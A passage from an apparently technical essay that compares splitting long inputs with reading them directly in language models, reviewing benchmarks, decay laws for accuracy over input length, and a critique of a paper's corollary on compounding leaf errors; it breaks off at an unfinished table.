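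Selective reading won 13 of the 14 comparisons, but its largest gains are poor evidence against direct reading because the models couldn't read the whole input. Opus 4.5 has a window of 200,000 tokens, and the RULER inputs had 256,000 or 500,000. On BABILong, which hides short facts in the text of books, even GPT-5.6 Sol can't have read everything. The benchmark has 550 questions at five lengths, up to a million tokens. If the questions were divided evenly among the lengths, the longest inputs alone would total 110 million tokens, but the full-input run used only 69.4 million.

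On LongBench v2, the GPT-5.6 Sol baseline took in an average of only 18,000 new tokens per question, although the inputs range from 8,000 words to about two million. The baseline probably read selectively as well. If so, this row mostly tests the effect of compaction.

AA-LCR and Counting-Stars are fairer tests because their inputs fit in both models' windows. AA-LCR consists of questions about sets of real documents that average 100,000 tokens, and in Counting-Stars the model must list 32 marked numbers scattered through a text. GPT-5.6 Sol gained one point or less on each, but Opus gained 19 points on AA-LCR. A short context may therefore help mainly when a model does poorly at reading the whole input directly.

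More reasoning could also explain some of the gains. On LOONG, whose questions draw on several reports, legal cases or papers, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote fewer than 100 tokens per question when it received the full input and about 3,900 when it read selectively with a 48,000-token limit. The longer answers include search commands, but they also gave the model more room to reason. Savant scored 84.5% on AA-LCR, presumably by reading the documents directly, which is about the same as Opus's 84.0% with selective reading. Savant is a newer model, so the comparison isn't controlled, but it suggests that reading directly can work equally well on documents of this length.

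On the agent tasks, Belcak and colleagues compared keeping the full record with replacing it by summaries at various limits. With summaries, Opus's accuracy changed by between -3.7 and +5.6 points, and GPT-5.6 Sol's by between -3.3 and +4.4. They also tried summarizing after every action on two benchmarks. Opus's accuracy stayed the same on one and rose 4.6 points on the other, while GPT-5.6 Sol's fell by 2.0 and 3.3 points.

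Summaries lowered accuracy for both models at all four limits on FRAMES, a set of questions that require combining information from 2 to 15 Wikipedia articles. The losses were small, between 1.3 and 3.7 points. Advocates of long windows would expect summaries to do harm on this kind of task.

A tight token limit can also hurt weaker models' results much more. Qwen 3 Coder Next, an open-weight model, solved 53.0% of the software problems in SWE-bench Verified with its full record and 3.6% when limited to 16,000 tokens. The researchers attribute the drop to its wordy output, which left little room for progress between summaries. All five open-weight models did worse on that benchmark at the tightest limit.

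### The savings in cost

The paper's estimated savings on long inputs range from 4.4 to 233 times, but customers wouldn't see those reductions on their bills, because the estimates assume that a provider would charge a fifth of its normal price for calls limited to 16,000 tokens. A fifth is plausible for the provider's own costs, since three open-weight models produced 3.6 to 7 times as many tokens per second on the same hardware when the researchers reduced the window from 256,000 tokens to 16,000.

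At list prices, selective reading still saved money on most of the long inputs. The cost of running GPT-5.6 Sol fell from $1,090 to $253 on LOONG with the 48,000-token limit, and from $37.60 to $11.60 on AA-LCR with the 16,000-token limit. On LongBench v2, it rose from $79.20 to $90.20.

On the agent tasks, summaries raised the cost of GPT-5.6 Sol at list prices in 21 of 22 configurations. Most of a growing record is text that the service has cached and bills at a tenth of the normal input price. Summaries reduce this cached text but usually add new input and output, which cost more. Summaries lowered the cost of Opus in 15 of the 22 configurations.

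### What keyword search can't replace

Dotson's warning about filtered data doesn't apply to this method, because the complete text stays on disk. Belcak and colleagues make the same point with the example of an agent that tosses coins. A fixed-size summary must eventually lose some results, so the agent can't reliably report any given earlier toss. If the scaffold also saves every result in a file, the agent can look up the toss there.

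But the agent has to know what to look up. The researchers attribute the perfect scores on the needle tests partly to words that the question and the hidden sentence share. Their benchmarks don't include OOLONG, where no keyword identifies the right lines. Some RULER tasks do involve the whole text, such as finding its most frequent words, but a short program can count those without a model reading the text.

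The researchers accept that some tasks may benefit from long contexts and that they haven't proved short ones sufficient for every task. Their results are strongest for questions whose evidence is small and searchable. A model that reads the whole input directly has an advantage, in principle, in finding a contradiction between two clauses that share no wording, provided that it can still combine facts at that length. Fern's 45% gives some reason to doubt that it can at ten million tokens.

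### Longer windows also help splitting

A longer window raises the limit on input length but does not remove it. An archive of 40 million tokens is ten times the size of Savant's window and four times the size of Fern's, so both models would still need a way to divide or search it.

Models with longer context windows could divide the input into far fewer pieces. Ignoring the space for instructions and answers, Savant would need ten pieces, while a model that takes 272,000 tokens would need 148. If two related clues are 50,000 tokens apart, randomly placed cuts would separate them about 18% of the time with the smaller pieces and about 1% of the time with Savant's. Using fewer pieces also leaves fewer partial answers to merge.

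Larger pieces help only if the model reads them accurately. In tests by Xu and colleagues, Llama 70B often did best with pieces of 4,000 to 16,000 tokens, although its window held 128,000. A model that reads long inputs more accurately can use larger pieces, and it may also make fewer mistakes in each leaf call. Testing whether splitting still helps would require running the same new model with and without splitting, because comparing Savant with an RLM built on GPT-5 would mix the effect of the method with that of the model.

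## How accuracy falls as the input grows

The theoretical case for splitting depends on how quickly direct inference loses accuracy. *The Y-Combinator for LLMs* (2026), which introduced λ-RLM, assumes that accuracy falls exponentially, as A₀ · ρ^(n/K). Proposition 3.1 of Xu and colleagues requires an even steeper fall, with log loss growing faster than linearly. If accuracy falls more slowly than this, splitting may be guaranteed to win only on inputs far longer than any that people use, or may never be guaranteed to win.

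The λ-RLM paper gives no measurements to support its formula. It allows ρ to equal 1, in which case extra length costs nothing.

### Telling the shapes apart

Taking the logarithm of the assumed law gives

ln A(n) = ln A₀ + (n/K) · ln ρ.

A plot of log accuracy against length is therefore a straight line if the decay is exponential. For a power law, A(n) = C · n^(−c), we have ln A(n) = ln C − c · ln n, so the plot is straight when length is also on a log scale. In the first plot, a downward bend means accuracy is falling faster than exponentially, as Proposition 3.1 requires, and an upward bend means it is falling more slowly.

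Suppose that accuracy is 90% at 100,000 tokens. It could then continue in these ways:

| Tokens | Power law | Exponential | Log loss grows with the square of length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 200,000 | 81% | 81% | 66% |
| 400,000 | 73% | 66% | 19% |
| 800,000 | 66% | 43% | 0.1% |

The power law and the exponential differ by only seven points at 400,000 tokens, which a 50-question test could easily miss. Telling them apart takes many questions or a wide range of lengths.

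The test's design can also change the shape of the curve. On questions with four options, accuracy levels off near 25% because the model can guess. Averaging across questions can also flatten the curve. If a model always answers half the questions correctly, and its accuracy on the other half drops by half every 100,000 tokens, the average goes from 100% to 75% to 62.5%. The first drop is a quarter of the accuracy and the second only a sixth, even though accuracy on the harder half falls exponentially.

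Testing whether K belongs in the formula requires comparing models with different windows. K is fixed for any single model, so the model's accuracy curve looks the same whether accuracy depends on the number of tokens or on the share of the window they fill.

### Chroma's study and OOLONG

Hong, Troynikov and Huber (2025), in Chroma's technical report *Context Rot*, tested 18 models in about 194,000 calls. Chroma sells retrieval software, so it benefits if customers distrust long inputs. In the main experiments, the researchers hid a sentence in a collection of essays or scientific papers and asked a question about it. They repeated this with eight input lengths and eleven positions for the sentence.

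Accuracy fell with length in every experiment, and it fell faster when the hidden sentence was less similar in meaning to the question. The better models could answer those questions in short inputs, so the questions weren't too difficult in themselves. One distractor lowered accuracy, and four lowered it further. If the question was about writing advice from a college classmate, for example, a distractor might give advice from a college professor. The position of the hidden sentence made no notable difference.

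Another experiment used 306 questions about chat histories that averaged 113,000 tokens. Every model did better when it received only the relevant passages, about 300 tokens. The gap was widest for Claude models, partly because they often declined to answer when unsure. This is good evidence that long inputs reduce accuracy, but two lengths aren't enough to determine the shape of the decline, since an exponential and a power law can both pass through any two falling points. The researchers also didn't fit a formula to their longer series of measurements.

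In *Oolong*, Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues (2025) built the OOLONG lists at every power of two from 1,000 to 4 million tokens, with 400 test questions per length. Most models they tested scored below 50% at 128,000 tokens. But a longer list also has more lines to classify, so the decline in accuracy reflects both longer text and more work.

The scoring rule can also produce an exponential by itself. For questions whose answer is a number, the score is 0.75 raised to the size of the error. Suppose that a model always miscounts by 2%. If the true count is 100, it is off by 2 and scores 56%. If the count is 400, it is off by 8 and scores 10%, and at 1,000 it scores 0.3%. The model is equally accurate in relative terms throughout, but its score decays exponentially with the count. (Questions about labels, dates and comparisons are scored simply as right or wrong.)

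Other failures occurred because models reached their output limits. DeepSeek R1 tried to label every line before answering, and 56.3% of the 2,400 runs the researchers examined contained no answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro increasingly exceeded its output limit on long lists and scored zero each time it did. Gemini 3 Pro clearly led on shorter lists but was about level with Claude Sonnet at 256,000 tokens, partly because of the output limit. More reasoning helped GPT-5-nano on short lists but made little difference beyond 64,000 tokens.

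DeepSeek R1 scored below random guessing on the lists but did much better on the benchmark's other half, which asks about dice rolls and spells in transcripts of a Dungeons & Dragons show. There it beat GPT-5-nano and o4-mini. So a model's decline on one task does not reliably predict its decline on another.

### Adding text to a fixed task

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, lengthened the input without changing the problem to be solved. They took short problems in arithmetic, general knowledge and programming, and put filler between the necessary information at the start of the input and the question at the end. In a separate test, they asked the models to recite the information word for word, to check that the models could still find it. With 30,000 tokens of filler, Llama 3.1 8B recited 970 of 1,000 general-knowledge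 problems perfectly, but its accuracy in solving them was 24.2% lower than without filler.

In one example problem, x1 is 100, x2 equals x1, and x3 is x2 plus 46. With 25,000 spaces before the question, the model correctly calculated that x2 is 100, but then wrote that it had no value for x2 and couldn't find x3.

Essays used as filler might distract a model, so the researchers also tried blank spaces and masked tokens. The model can't attend to masked filler, but the filler still takes up positions, so the model treats the information as far from the question. Accuracy fell even with masking. The table shows accuracy in percent for three of the eight combinations of model and task. GSM8K consists of arithmetic problems, and MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions.

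| Masked tokens | Mistral 7B, GSM8K | Llama 8B, GSM8K | Llama 8B, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64.5 | 86.1 | 62.8 |
| 3,750 | 62.4 | 84.4 | 51.5 |
| 7,500 | 59.7 | 82.8 | 46.9 |
| 15,000 | 56.3 | 81.8 | 47.3 |
| 30,000 | 49.4 | 66.5 | 41.7 |

Mistral's decline is almost exactly exponential. An exponential curve through its first and last scores predicts 62.4, 60.3 and 56.4 for the three in between. Llama's decline on the same arithmetic problems is steeper than exponential at the end, because most of the loss comes after 15,000 tokens. On MMLU, in the same experiment, more than half of Llama's loss comes within the first 3,750 tokens and its accuracy then levels off, so the decline is slower than exponential.

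The larger commercial models lost much less. With 30,000 blank spaces, GPT-4o lost 7.0 points on GSM8K, 1.0 on MMLU and nothing on a task of adding up variables. Gemini 2.0 gained 6.2 points on GSM8K.

Du and colleagues also tested a remedy related to splitting. They had Mistral recite the relevant information, then solve the problem from a new, shorter prompt containing only the recitation and the question. When the original input included about 26,000 tokens of essays, this raised Mistral's GSM8K accuracy from 35.5% to 66.7%.

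### Is length itself the cause?

In *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, Liu (2026) disputes that length alone lowers accuracy. Liu tested five models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters on a lookup task, in which a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" is hidden in other text. When that text was neutral filler, such as random words or one repeated sentence, Qwen2.5-1.5B remained at least 96% accurate up to 32,000 tokens.

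Masking the same filler lowered Qwen's accuracy by 46 points, while leaving it visible did not lower accuracy, so the masking itself probably caused the drop. Liu argues that masking creates long gaps in the position numbers, and that the model never saw such gaps in training. Blank spaces have a similar problem. On MMLU, the same Qwen model scored 59.1% without filler, 57.5% with about 4,000 tokens of neutral text, 53.9% with that text masked and 36.0% with blank spaces.

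This undermines the evidence from masks and spaces, but not all the evidence for a length effect. Du and colleagues also found large losses with ordinary essays, and Liu didn't test visible neutral filler on MMLU beyond 4,096 tokens. Looking up a code may also be much less sensitive to length than solving a problem.

Liu's explanation is that other text competes with the relevant sentence for attention. If s* is the attention score of the relevant text and sⱼ are the scores of everything else, the relevant text receives the share

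a* = e^(s*) / (e^(s*) + Σ e^(sⱼ)).

Thousands of unrelated tokens with very low scores add little to the sum, but a few close imitations can add a lot. In 126,473 trials, the logarithm of 1/a* explained 35% to 58% of the variation in loss, depending on the model, while the logarithm of length explained 2% to 8%.

When Liu filled the text with other "secret code" sentences, Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy fell to between 11% and 21% at 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. This result is weakened by added sentences that gave a different code for the same river. Liu describes nothing in the text that would identify the right code, so even a perfect reader would have to guess. An input of 32,000 tokens contained about 50 such contradictions on average. In inputs of up to 2,048 tokens that had none, accuracy stayed at 97% or higher despite many similar sentences about other things.

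Real documents contain contradictions too, and longer collections probably contain more of them. Splitting only passes them on to the merge step.

### Tokens or share of the window?

Du and colleagues' results can also test the K in the exponential law, because Llama 3.1 8B has a window of 128,000 tokens and Mistral 7B has one of 32,000. At 30,000 masked tokens, Mistral's window was almost full and Llama's less than a quarter full. If the share of the window filled determined the decline, and both models had the same ρ, Llama should have lost far less accuracy than Mistral.

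Llama did not lose less accuracy than Mistral on any of the four tests. Both models lost 52% of their original accuracy on adding variables and 23% on GSM8K. Llama lost more than Mistral on MMLU (34% against 22%) and programming (87% against 23%). Under the formula, Llama would have kept about 83% of its accuracy on adding variables, but it kept 48%. The models differ in more than their windows, and masking is an unusual kind of input, but these results fit a decline that depends on the number of tokens much better than one that depends on n/K.

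Position effects seem to depend more on the share of the window that the input fills. Earlier studies disagreed about whether models are "lost in the middle", meaning they use information at the beginning and end of an input better than information in between. Veseli, Chibane and colleagues (2025) suspected in *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits* that the studies disagreed because some had filled much more of the window than others. They tested six models with windows from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. They placed a short passage of facts, such as who is younger than whom, at the beginning, middle or end of irrelevant text, and varied the input's length from 6% to 100% of the window.

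When the input filled up to about half of the context window, the models were least accurate on information in the middle. With longer inputs, accuracy dropped for information at the beginning, often to the level of the middle or below, but held up for information at the end. When the window was nearly full, the models generally did better the closer the information was to the end. The trends were similar across models, although half a window is 4,000 tokens for some and 64,000 for others.

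They infer that most of the position effect comes from models failing to find the facts. For each reasoning question, they also asked a simpler question about one of the facts it required. When a model answered the simpler question correctly, accuracy on the reasoning question was 72% to 82%, depending on the model, and varied little with position. When it answered the simpler question incorrectly, accuracy was 35% to 52%, close to guessing on true-or-false questions.

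A model that reads the file directly may therefore stop finding a clause on page 1 as the file fills its context window, while still answering questions about the last few pages correctly. Its average accuracy then covers questions on which accuracy falls at different rates, so no single ρ describes them all.

### Formulas fitted to measured curves

*Agent Memory as Rate-Limited Filtering* (2026) compares the candidate formulas. It measures how well three models use a log at six lengths, the longest 32 times the shortest. The paper then fits each formula to the results at five lengths and predicts the result at the sixth, leaving out each length in turn. It also uses the results at the four shortest lengths to predict those at the two longest.

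For two Qwen2.5 models, the exponential best predicted the score at a length left out of the fit, with errors of about 0.03 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect performance scores 1. The power law and a formula based on interference between entries did worst, with errors of 0.04 to 0.07. The plain exponential failed for the third model, phi-4, predicting a score 0.15 too low for the longest log. An exponential that levels off at 0.66 fitted phi-4's scores well but predicted left-out lengths no better than the power law did.

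These results modestly support an exponential, but they come from three fairly small models and a single kind of task. The phi-4 result shows that a curve that fits short inputs can greatly underestimate accuracy on long ones.

There is also a theoretical reason to expect something other than an exponential. *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize* (2026) analyzes an attention mechanism that looks for a token at a fixed distance. The attention weight on the target is approximately

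1 / (α + c · (L − 1)),

where L is the input length and α and c are constants. With α equal to 1 and c to 0.001, the target gets about half of the attention at 1,000 tokens, 9% at 10,000 and 1% at 100,000. For large L, each doubling of the length roughly halves the weight, which is a power law.

Accuracy need not follow the same curve as attention. In Liu's tests, Qwen2.5-1.5B lost almost no accuracy until the attention on the relevant text fell to about 35%, and then it failed quickly. So if attention is diluted gradually, accuracy could stay nearly flat for a long stretch and then fall steeply. A plot of log accuracy would then bend downward.

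### MRCR scores up to a million tokens

Most of the tests above stop well short of a million tokens. OpenAI publishes scores up to that length for MRCR (multi-round co-reference resolution), in which the model reads a long conversation containing several similar requests and has to retrieve a particular one, such as the fifth. The eight-needle version contains eight similar requests. The scores below, in percent, come from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) and its announcement of GPT-6 Astra. A dash means neither page gives a score.

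| Model | 128K–256K tokens | 256K–512K tokens | 512K–1M tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 100.0 | 96.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 91.5 | 73.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5 | 81.5 | 74.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 59.2 | – | 32.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 79.3 | 57.5 | 36.6 |

OpenAI's score near a million tokens rose from 36.6% with GPT-5.4 in early 2026 to 74.0% with GPT-5.5 in April and 96.3% with GPT-6 Astra in September. GPT-5.4 may not have been the best model of its time at this length. besthub.dev's *Opus 4.6 Unlocks Full 1M‑Token Context* gives 65.1% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, but it also lists GPT-5.4's 36.6% under the wrong range of lengths, so its figures may be unreliable.

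GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 both accept about a million tokens, so window size can't explain the difference between them. In the exponential law, the difference would have to come from ρ. If K is a million and both curves start at 100%, the scores in the last column, at about 768,000 tokens, give a ρ of about 0.27 for GPT-5.4 and 0.68 for GPT-5.5. An argument that treats ρ as a fixed property of direct inference can therefore go out of date within months.

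Some of the improvement may be specific to MRCR, since developers can train models on similar tasks. But GPT-5.5 also did better on Graphwalks, in which a model must trace connections through a large network. On one version, it scored 45.4% at a million tokens, compared with 9.4% for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.5 scored 73.7% at 256,000 tokens, so its score fell more between the two lengths than it did on MRCR. Hong and colleagues point out that a longer Graphwalks input also contains a larger network, which makes the task itself harder.

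OpenAI's full results for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 cover eight ranges of input length. The third column shows an exponential curve that starts at 100% and passes through GPT-5.4's last score, with the midpoint of each range taken as the length.

| Tokens | GPT-5.4 | Exponential for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4K–8K | 97.3 | 99.2 | 98.1 |
| 8K–16K | 91.4 | 98.4 | 93.0 |
| 16K–32K | 97.2 | 96.9 | 96.5 |
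| 32K–64K | 90.5 | 93.9 | 90.0 |
| 64K–128K | 86.0 | 88.2 | 83.1 |
| 128K–256K | 79.3 | 77.8 | 87.5 |
| 256K–512K | 57.5 | 60.5 | 81.5 |
| 512K–1M | 36.6 | 36.6 | 74.0 |

The exponential fits GPT-5.4's scores to within 3.4 points, except for the dip at 8,000 to 16,000 tokens, and it implies that accuracy halves about every 530,000 tokens. A single power law can't fit these scores, because accuracy falls by a few points with each early doubling of length and by about 20 points with each of the last two.

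GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy fell faster than exponentially, as Proposition 3.1 requires, whereas GPT-5.4's decline was close to exponential. Sol scored 91.5% at one length and 73.8% at twice that length. An exponential curve that starts at 100% and passes through 91.5% would reach 83.7% at the doubled length, and starting the curve below 100% would make the gap larger. GPT-6 Astra's accuracy has fallen too little for its two scores to show the shape of its decline.

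### Predicting accuracy at ten million tokens

GPT-5.5's scores show how much the choice of formula matters. It scored 87.5% on inputs of 128,000 to 256,000 tokens and 74.0% on inputs of 512,000 to a million. Taking the midpoint of each range, these are scores at about 192,000 and 768,000 tokens.

If accuracy decays exponentially, its log falls by the same amount for every added token. The log fell by 0.168 over 576,000 tokens. Going from 768,000 to ten million tokens adds 9.23 million, about 16 times as many, so the log would fall by a further 2.69. The predicted accuracy is 74.0% · e^(−2.69), or about 5%.

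Under a power law, the natural log of accuracy falls by the same amount each time the length doubles. The length doubled twice between the two scores, and the log fell by 0.084 per doubling. Ten million is about 3.7 doublings beyond 768,000, so the log would fall by another 0.31. The predicted accuracy is 74.0% · e^(−0.31), or about 54%.

| Tokens | Exponential | Power law | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
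| 96,000 | 90.0% | 95.1% | 83.1% |
| 192,000 | 87.5% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| 384,000 | 82.7% | 80.5% | 81.5% |
| 768,000 | 74.0% | 74.0% | 74.0% |
| 10,000,000 | 5% | 54% | – |

At 384,000 tokens, the measured score is almost exactly midway between the two predictions. The score at 96,000 tokens is below both predictions and also below the score at 192,000 tokens, so the measurements are probably uncertain by several points. The power law also gives scores above 100% for inputs shorter than about 64,000 tokens, so it could describe only the part of the curve beyond that length.

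The predictions also depend on which points are used. If the curves pass through the score at 96,000 tokens instead of the one at 192,000, the exponential predicts 15% at ten million tokens and the power law predicts 64%.

GPT-5.5 can't take an input of ten million tokens, so these are predictions for a hypothetical version with a larger window. A splitting system that got 40% right at that length would be far better than direct inference if accuracy fell exponentially, but clearly worse if it followed the power law. Scores from Savant, which takes four million tokens, and Fern, which takes ten million, could narrow the range if their developers published them for one task at many lengths.

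### Errors in long outputs

A well-known argument about exponential decay concerns the text a model writes, although people sometimes apply it to the text it reads. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, traces its best-known form to the AI researcher Yann LeCun. If each token that a model writes has a probability e of being wrong, the probability that all n output tokens are right is

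(1 − e)^n.

With an error rate of 1% per token, the chance of a flawless text halves about every 70 tokens, and with 0.1%, about every 700. In the formula, n counts only the tokens the model writes, so it is very small when a model reads a million tokens and answers with a name.

The formula assumes that the error rate is constant, that errors are independent and that the model can never recover from one. Miranda accepts the algebra but questions whether real systems meet these conditions. For instance, a model writing a mathematical proof can use a program to check each step and try again after a mistake. Miranda proposes testing a rival formula in which the model moves between being on track and off track, with some chance of recovery at every step.

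Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, reply that most tokens carry little risk. They separate k key tokens, whose correctness depends on distant context or on knowledge, from the rest, which grammar and the nearby text largely determine:

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)^k · (1 − e_non)^(n−k).

If e_non, the error rate on non-key tokens, is close to zero, only the key tokens matter. By one measurement, about 9% of the tokens in ordinary text depend strongly on distant context, which makes about 90 key tokens in a text of 1,000. If the error rate is 1% on those and zero on the rest, the chance of a flawless text is about 40%. The simple formula, which applies the 1% rate to every token, gives 0.004%.

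But if the share of key tokens stays at 9%, the decay is still exponential, only slower. A text of 10,000 tokens would have 900 key tokens and about a 0.01% chance of being flawless. The decay stops being exponential only if the number of key tokens (k) grows more slowly than the length of the text (n). If k grows with the logarithm of n, the chance of a flawless text falls as a power law, and if k stops growing, so does the total risk. Arbuzov and colleagues suggest that a book-length argument involves a limited number of critical decisions, but elsewhere they say that under their theory the ratio of k to n should be stable, which means k would grow in proportion to n. They acknowledge that they haven't fitted their formula to data.

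An agent's outputs become part of its input, so tasks with more steps also produce longer inputs. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) separates the two effects by varying the number of dependent steps in a task, from 2 to 32, and the amount of text in the agent's context. In these tasks, the number of steps drove the decline. Each doubling of the steps lowered the odds of success by about 36%. When the researchers padded the context with extra text, the agents did worse overall, but the odds fell at about the same rate, 33% per doubling. When they compressed the context, the odds fell faster, by about half per doubling.

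Some tasks with long inputs also require long outputs. Hong and colleagues asked models to copy a list of up to 10,000 words that were all the same except one, such as "apples" among thousands of "apple". All the models got worse as the list grew, and they placed the odd word most accurately when it came near the beginning. Because the output was as long as the input, it's unclear whether the mistakes came from reading or writing. The same problem arises in OOLONG when a model labels every line before it answers.

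## Whether errors in the pieces multiply

The worst case of Theorem 3 requires every leaf to be correct, but Corollary 5 counts only the rounds of cutting. The corollary's power law comes entirely from that change. There seems to be no published correction or critique of this step. The calculations below aren't in the λ-RLM paper, but they mostly combine its formulas.

### From leaves to levels

Suppose a program splits an input in half and keeps halving the pieces, for five rounds in all, which produces 32 leaves. If the model reads each leaf correctly with probability A(τ), independently of the others, the probability that it reads all of them correctly is A(τ)^32. The proof of Theorem 3 uses the same expression, with k^d leaves instead of 32. Since k^d is at least n/τ, the exponent grows in proportion to the input's length, and accuracy falls exponentially.

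The λ-RLM developers then rewrite this bound as

(n/τ)^(log_k A(τ)) · A⊕^d.

By the rules of logarithms, the first factor equals A(τ)^(log_k(n/τ)), which is A(τ)^d when the pieces divide evenly. In the example, the exponent drops from 32 to 5. A(τ)^5 is the probability that five particular leaves are correct, regardless of whether the other 27 are.

The planner in the paper's appendix makes the same substitution. It checks whether A(K)^d · A⊕^d reaches the target accuracy, and if not, it raises k, because more pieces per cut mean fewer rounds. It therefore calculates the same accuracy for one round with 1,000 leaves as for one round with five. If the model gets 85% of leaves right and code merges perfectly, that accuracy is 85%. But if every leaf has to be right, the true accuracy is 44% for five leaves and practically zero for 1,000.

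Counting rounds would make sense if the model chose which half of the input to search in each round and read only the final piece. Finding one piece among 32 would then take five choices and one reading, and a mistake in any of them would spoil the answer. In λ-RLM, code splits the input, so the model makes no such choices.

### Putting the decay law into the theorem

The developers assume that the accuracy of a direct call is A₀ · ρ^(n/K). A leaf of τ tokens is also a direct call, so its accuracy should be A₀ · ρ^(τ/K). If all n/τ leaves have to be right and merging is perfect, the accuracy of the whole system is

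A(τ)^(n/τ) = A₀^(n/τ) · ρ^(n/K).

The exponential factor, ρ^(n/K), is the same as for direct inference. Smaller pieces are easier to read, but there are more of them, and under this law the two effects cancel exactly. The formulas differ only in how often they include A₀, the accuracy on a very short input, which appears once for direct inference and once per leaf for splitting. Under the developers' own assumptions, splitting matches direct inference on these tasks only if A₀ is 1, and otherwise does worse.

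For example, suppose ρ is 0.5 and A₀ is 0.95. The input is eight windows long, each leaf is a quarter of a window, and merging is perfect. The program halves every piece in each round, so five rounds produce 32 leaves, each with an accuracy of about 80%.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Direct inference, by the formula | 0.37% |
| Splitting, all 32 leaves must be right | 0.076% |
| Splitting, by Corollary 5's count | 33% |
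| Splitting, only one leaf matters | 80% |
| Splitting, one leaf matters, and each of the others has a 1% chance of a false alarm | 58.5% |

Corollary 5 gives its figure as a lower bound for the worst case, but the actual worst case is more than 400 times lower. The same correction, counting leaves instead of rounds, applies if A₀ is 1 and each leaf is one window long and 90% accurate. For an input of 16 windows, it lowers the calculated accuracy of splitting from 66% (0.9⁴, for four rounds) to 19% (0.9¹⁶, for 16 leaves), the same as direct inference.

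This removes the theoretical reason to expect that splitting must do better on such tasks once the input is long enough. It is not a reason to use direct inference, because neither method is usable at 0.37% or 0.076%.

### The break-even rule

The rule behind this result applies to any decay curve. Let g(x) be the log loss of one call on x tokens, meaning −ln A(x). When every piece has to be right, splitting has a total log loss of (n/τ) · g(τ), while direct inference has a log loss of g(n). Splitting is therefore more accurate if

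g(τ)/τ < g(n)/n.

Splitting beats reading the input directly if the log loss per token is lower in a short piece than in the whole input, which happens when log loss grows faster than length. If log loss grows more slowly than length, splitting does worse. Under exponential decay, the log loss per token is the same at every length, so the two methods tie (leaving A₀ aside).

The table uses the same 32 leaves and an input eight windows long. In each row, the model is 50% accurate on an input exactly one window long.

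| Log loss proportional to | Direct inference | All 32 leaves right |
|---|---|---|
| (n/K)² | practically 0% | 25% |
| n/K | 0.39% | 0.39% |
| √(n/K) | 14% | 0.0015% |

In the first row, a leaf a quarter of a window long has a sixteenth of the log loss of a full window, so 32 leaves together have the same log loss as two full windows. In the last row, each leaf has half the log loss of a full window, so the 32 leaves together have the same log loss as 16 full windows.

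With leaves of a fixed size, the chance that all of them are right falls exponentially in n, however direct accuracy falls. Splitting helps if direct accuracy falls faster than that. If direct accuracy follows a power law, splitting replaces power-law decay with exponential decay, the opposite of the result in Corollary 5.

Proposition 3.1 of *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?* covers the first row and guarantees that splitting beats direct reading once the input is long enough. Under the break-even rule, splitting does worse at every length if every piece has to be right and log loss grows more slowly than length. Losses from cutting and merging put splitting further behind. OpenAI's MRCR scores can't be used to tell which row applies, because they measure how well a model retrieves one passage, and few users need every piece of a conversation to find one passage.

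For labeling tasks, the rule favors splitting even when context rot is mild. Suppose a model has to label 1,000 messages, and its error rate per message depends only on how much text is in the call. If the rate is the same in short and long calls, splitting makes no difference. If the rate is 0.2% when the model reads all the messages at once and 0.1% when it reads them in batches, splitting raises the chance of getting every label right from 14% to 37%. If the error rate per message rises at all with the length of the call, the total log loss grows faster than length.

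### A similar rule for chains of steps

Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, derive a closely related rule for agents that work through a series of dependent steps. In their model, each step adds text to the agent's context, and the chance of failing a step can depend on how much text is there. A fresh agent can take over with a short context, but it has to rely on a summary, which adds a loss they call the handoff tax. If the failure rate doesn't depend on the amount of text, splitting the steps among agents never beats using a single agent. If it does, splitting is better when it avoids more loss than the handoff tax adds.

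The paper's example is an agent reconciling a ledger. Each transaction adds 400 tokens, which raises the log loss of the next step by 0.002, and each handoff adds 0.02 to the total loss. Handing over after every transaction gives a lower total loss once the ledger reaches 22 transactions. For a long ledger, the best number of steps per agent is about √(2 · 0.02 / 0.002), or 4.5.

Anchan and Sen then tested the model on computer-generated ledgers with gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight language model from OpenAI. They measured how its error rate rose with context length and how much error a handoff added. From these measurements they predicted that agents handling five transactions each would start to outperform a single agent at 10 transactions. The divided system did better at all three lengths tested (20, 50 and 100 transactions), and its success rate was within nine percentage points of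 the prediction each time. They tested nothing shorter than 20 transactions, so the results don't show whether the advantage starts at 10.

The answer can also depend on what counts as a failure. In a pilot, the same model solved arithmetic problems after up to 63,000 tokens of irrelevant text. It got the number wrong in 5.5% of responses with no added text and in 6.0% with the most added text. But the share of responses that left out the required answer line rose from zero to 25.5%. Shorter contexts would therefore help a program that looks for that line but make almost no difference to a person reading the responses. Anchan and Sen expect that repeating the format instruction next to the question would remove much of the problem, which is much simpler than splitting the input.

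### One relevant piece and many false alarms

If only one leaf contains the answer, the other 31 don't have to find anything. This is the case in which Corollary 5 has accuracy staying at A(τ) however long the input gets. But those leaves still have to report that they found nothing. If each one reports a false match with probability f, and any false match spoils the final answer, accuracy is

A(τ) · (1 − f)^(n/τ − 1).

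With a false alarm rate of 1%, accuracy falls from 80% to 58.5% with 32 leaves and to 3% with 320. It halves about every 69 leaves, so the decay is exponential again. The developers' assumption of a perfect merge step doesn't rule this out, because they define A⊕ as the chance of a correct result when all the partial results are correct, and a false alarm is an incorrect partial result.

A direct call can settle on the wrong passage too, but its measured accuracy already includes such mistakes.

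False alarms also limit how small the pieces should be. The next table uses the decay law and eight-window input from the earlier example and assumes a 1% false alarm rate per leaf, whatever its size.

| Leaf length | Leaves | Relevant leaf right | No false alarms | Both |
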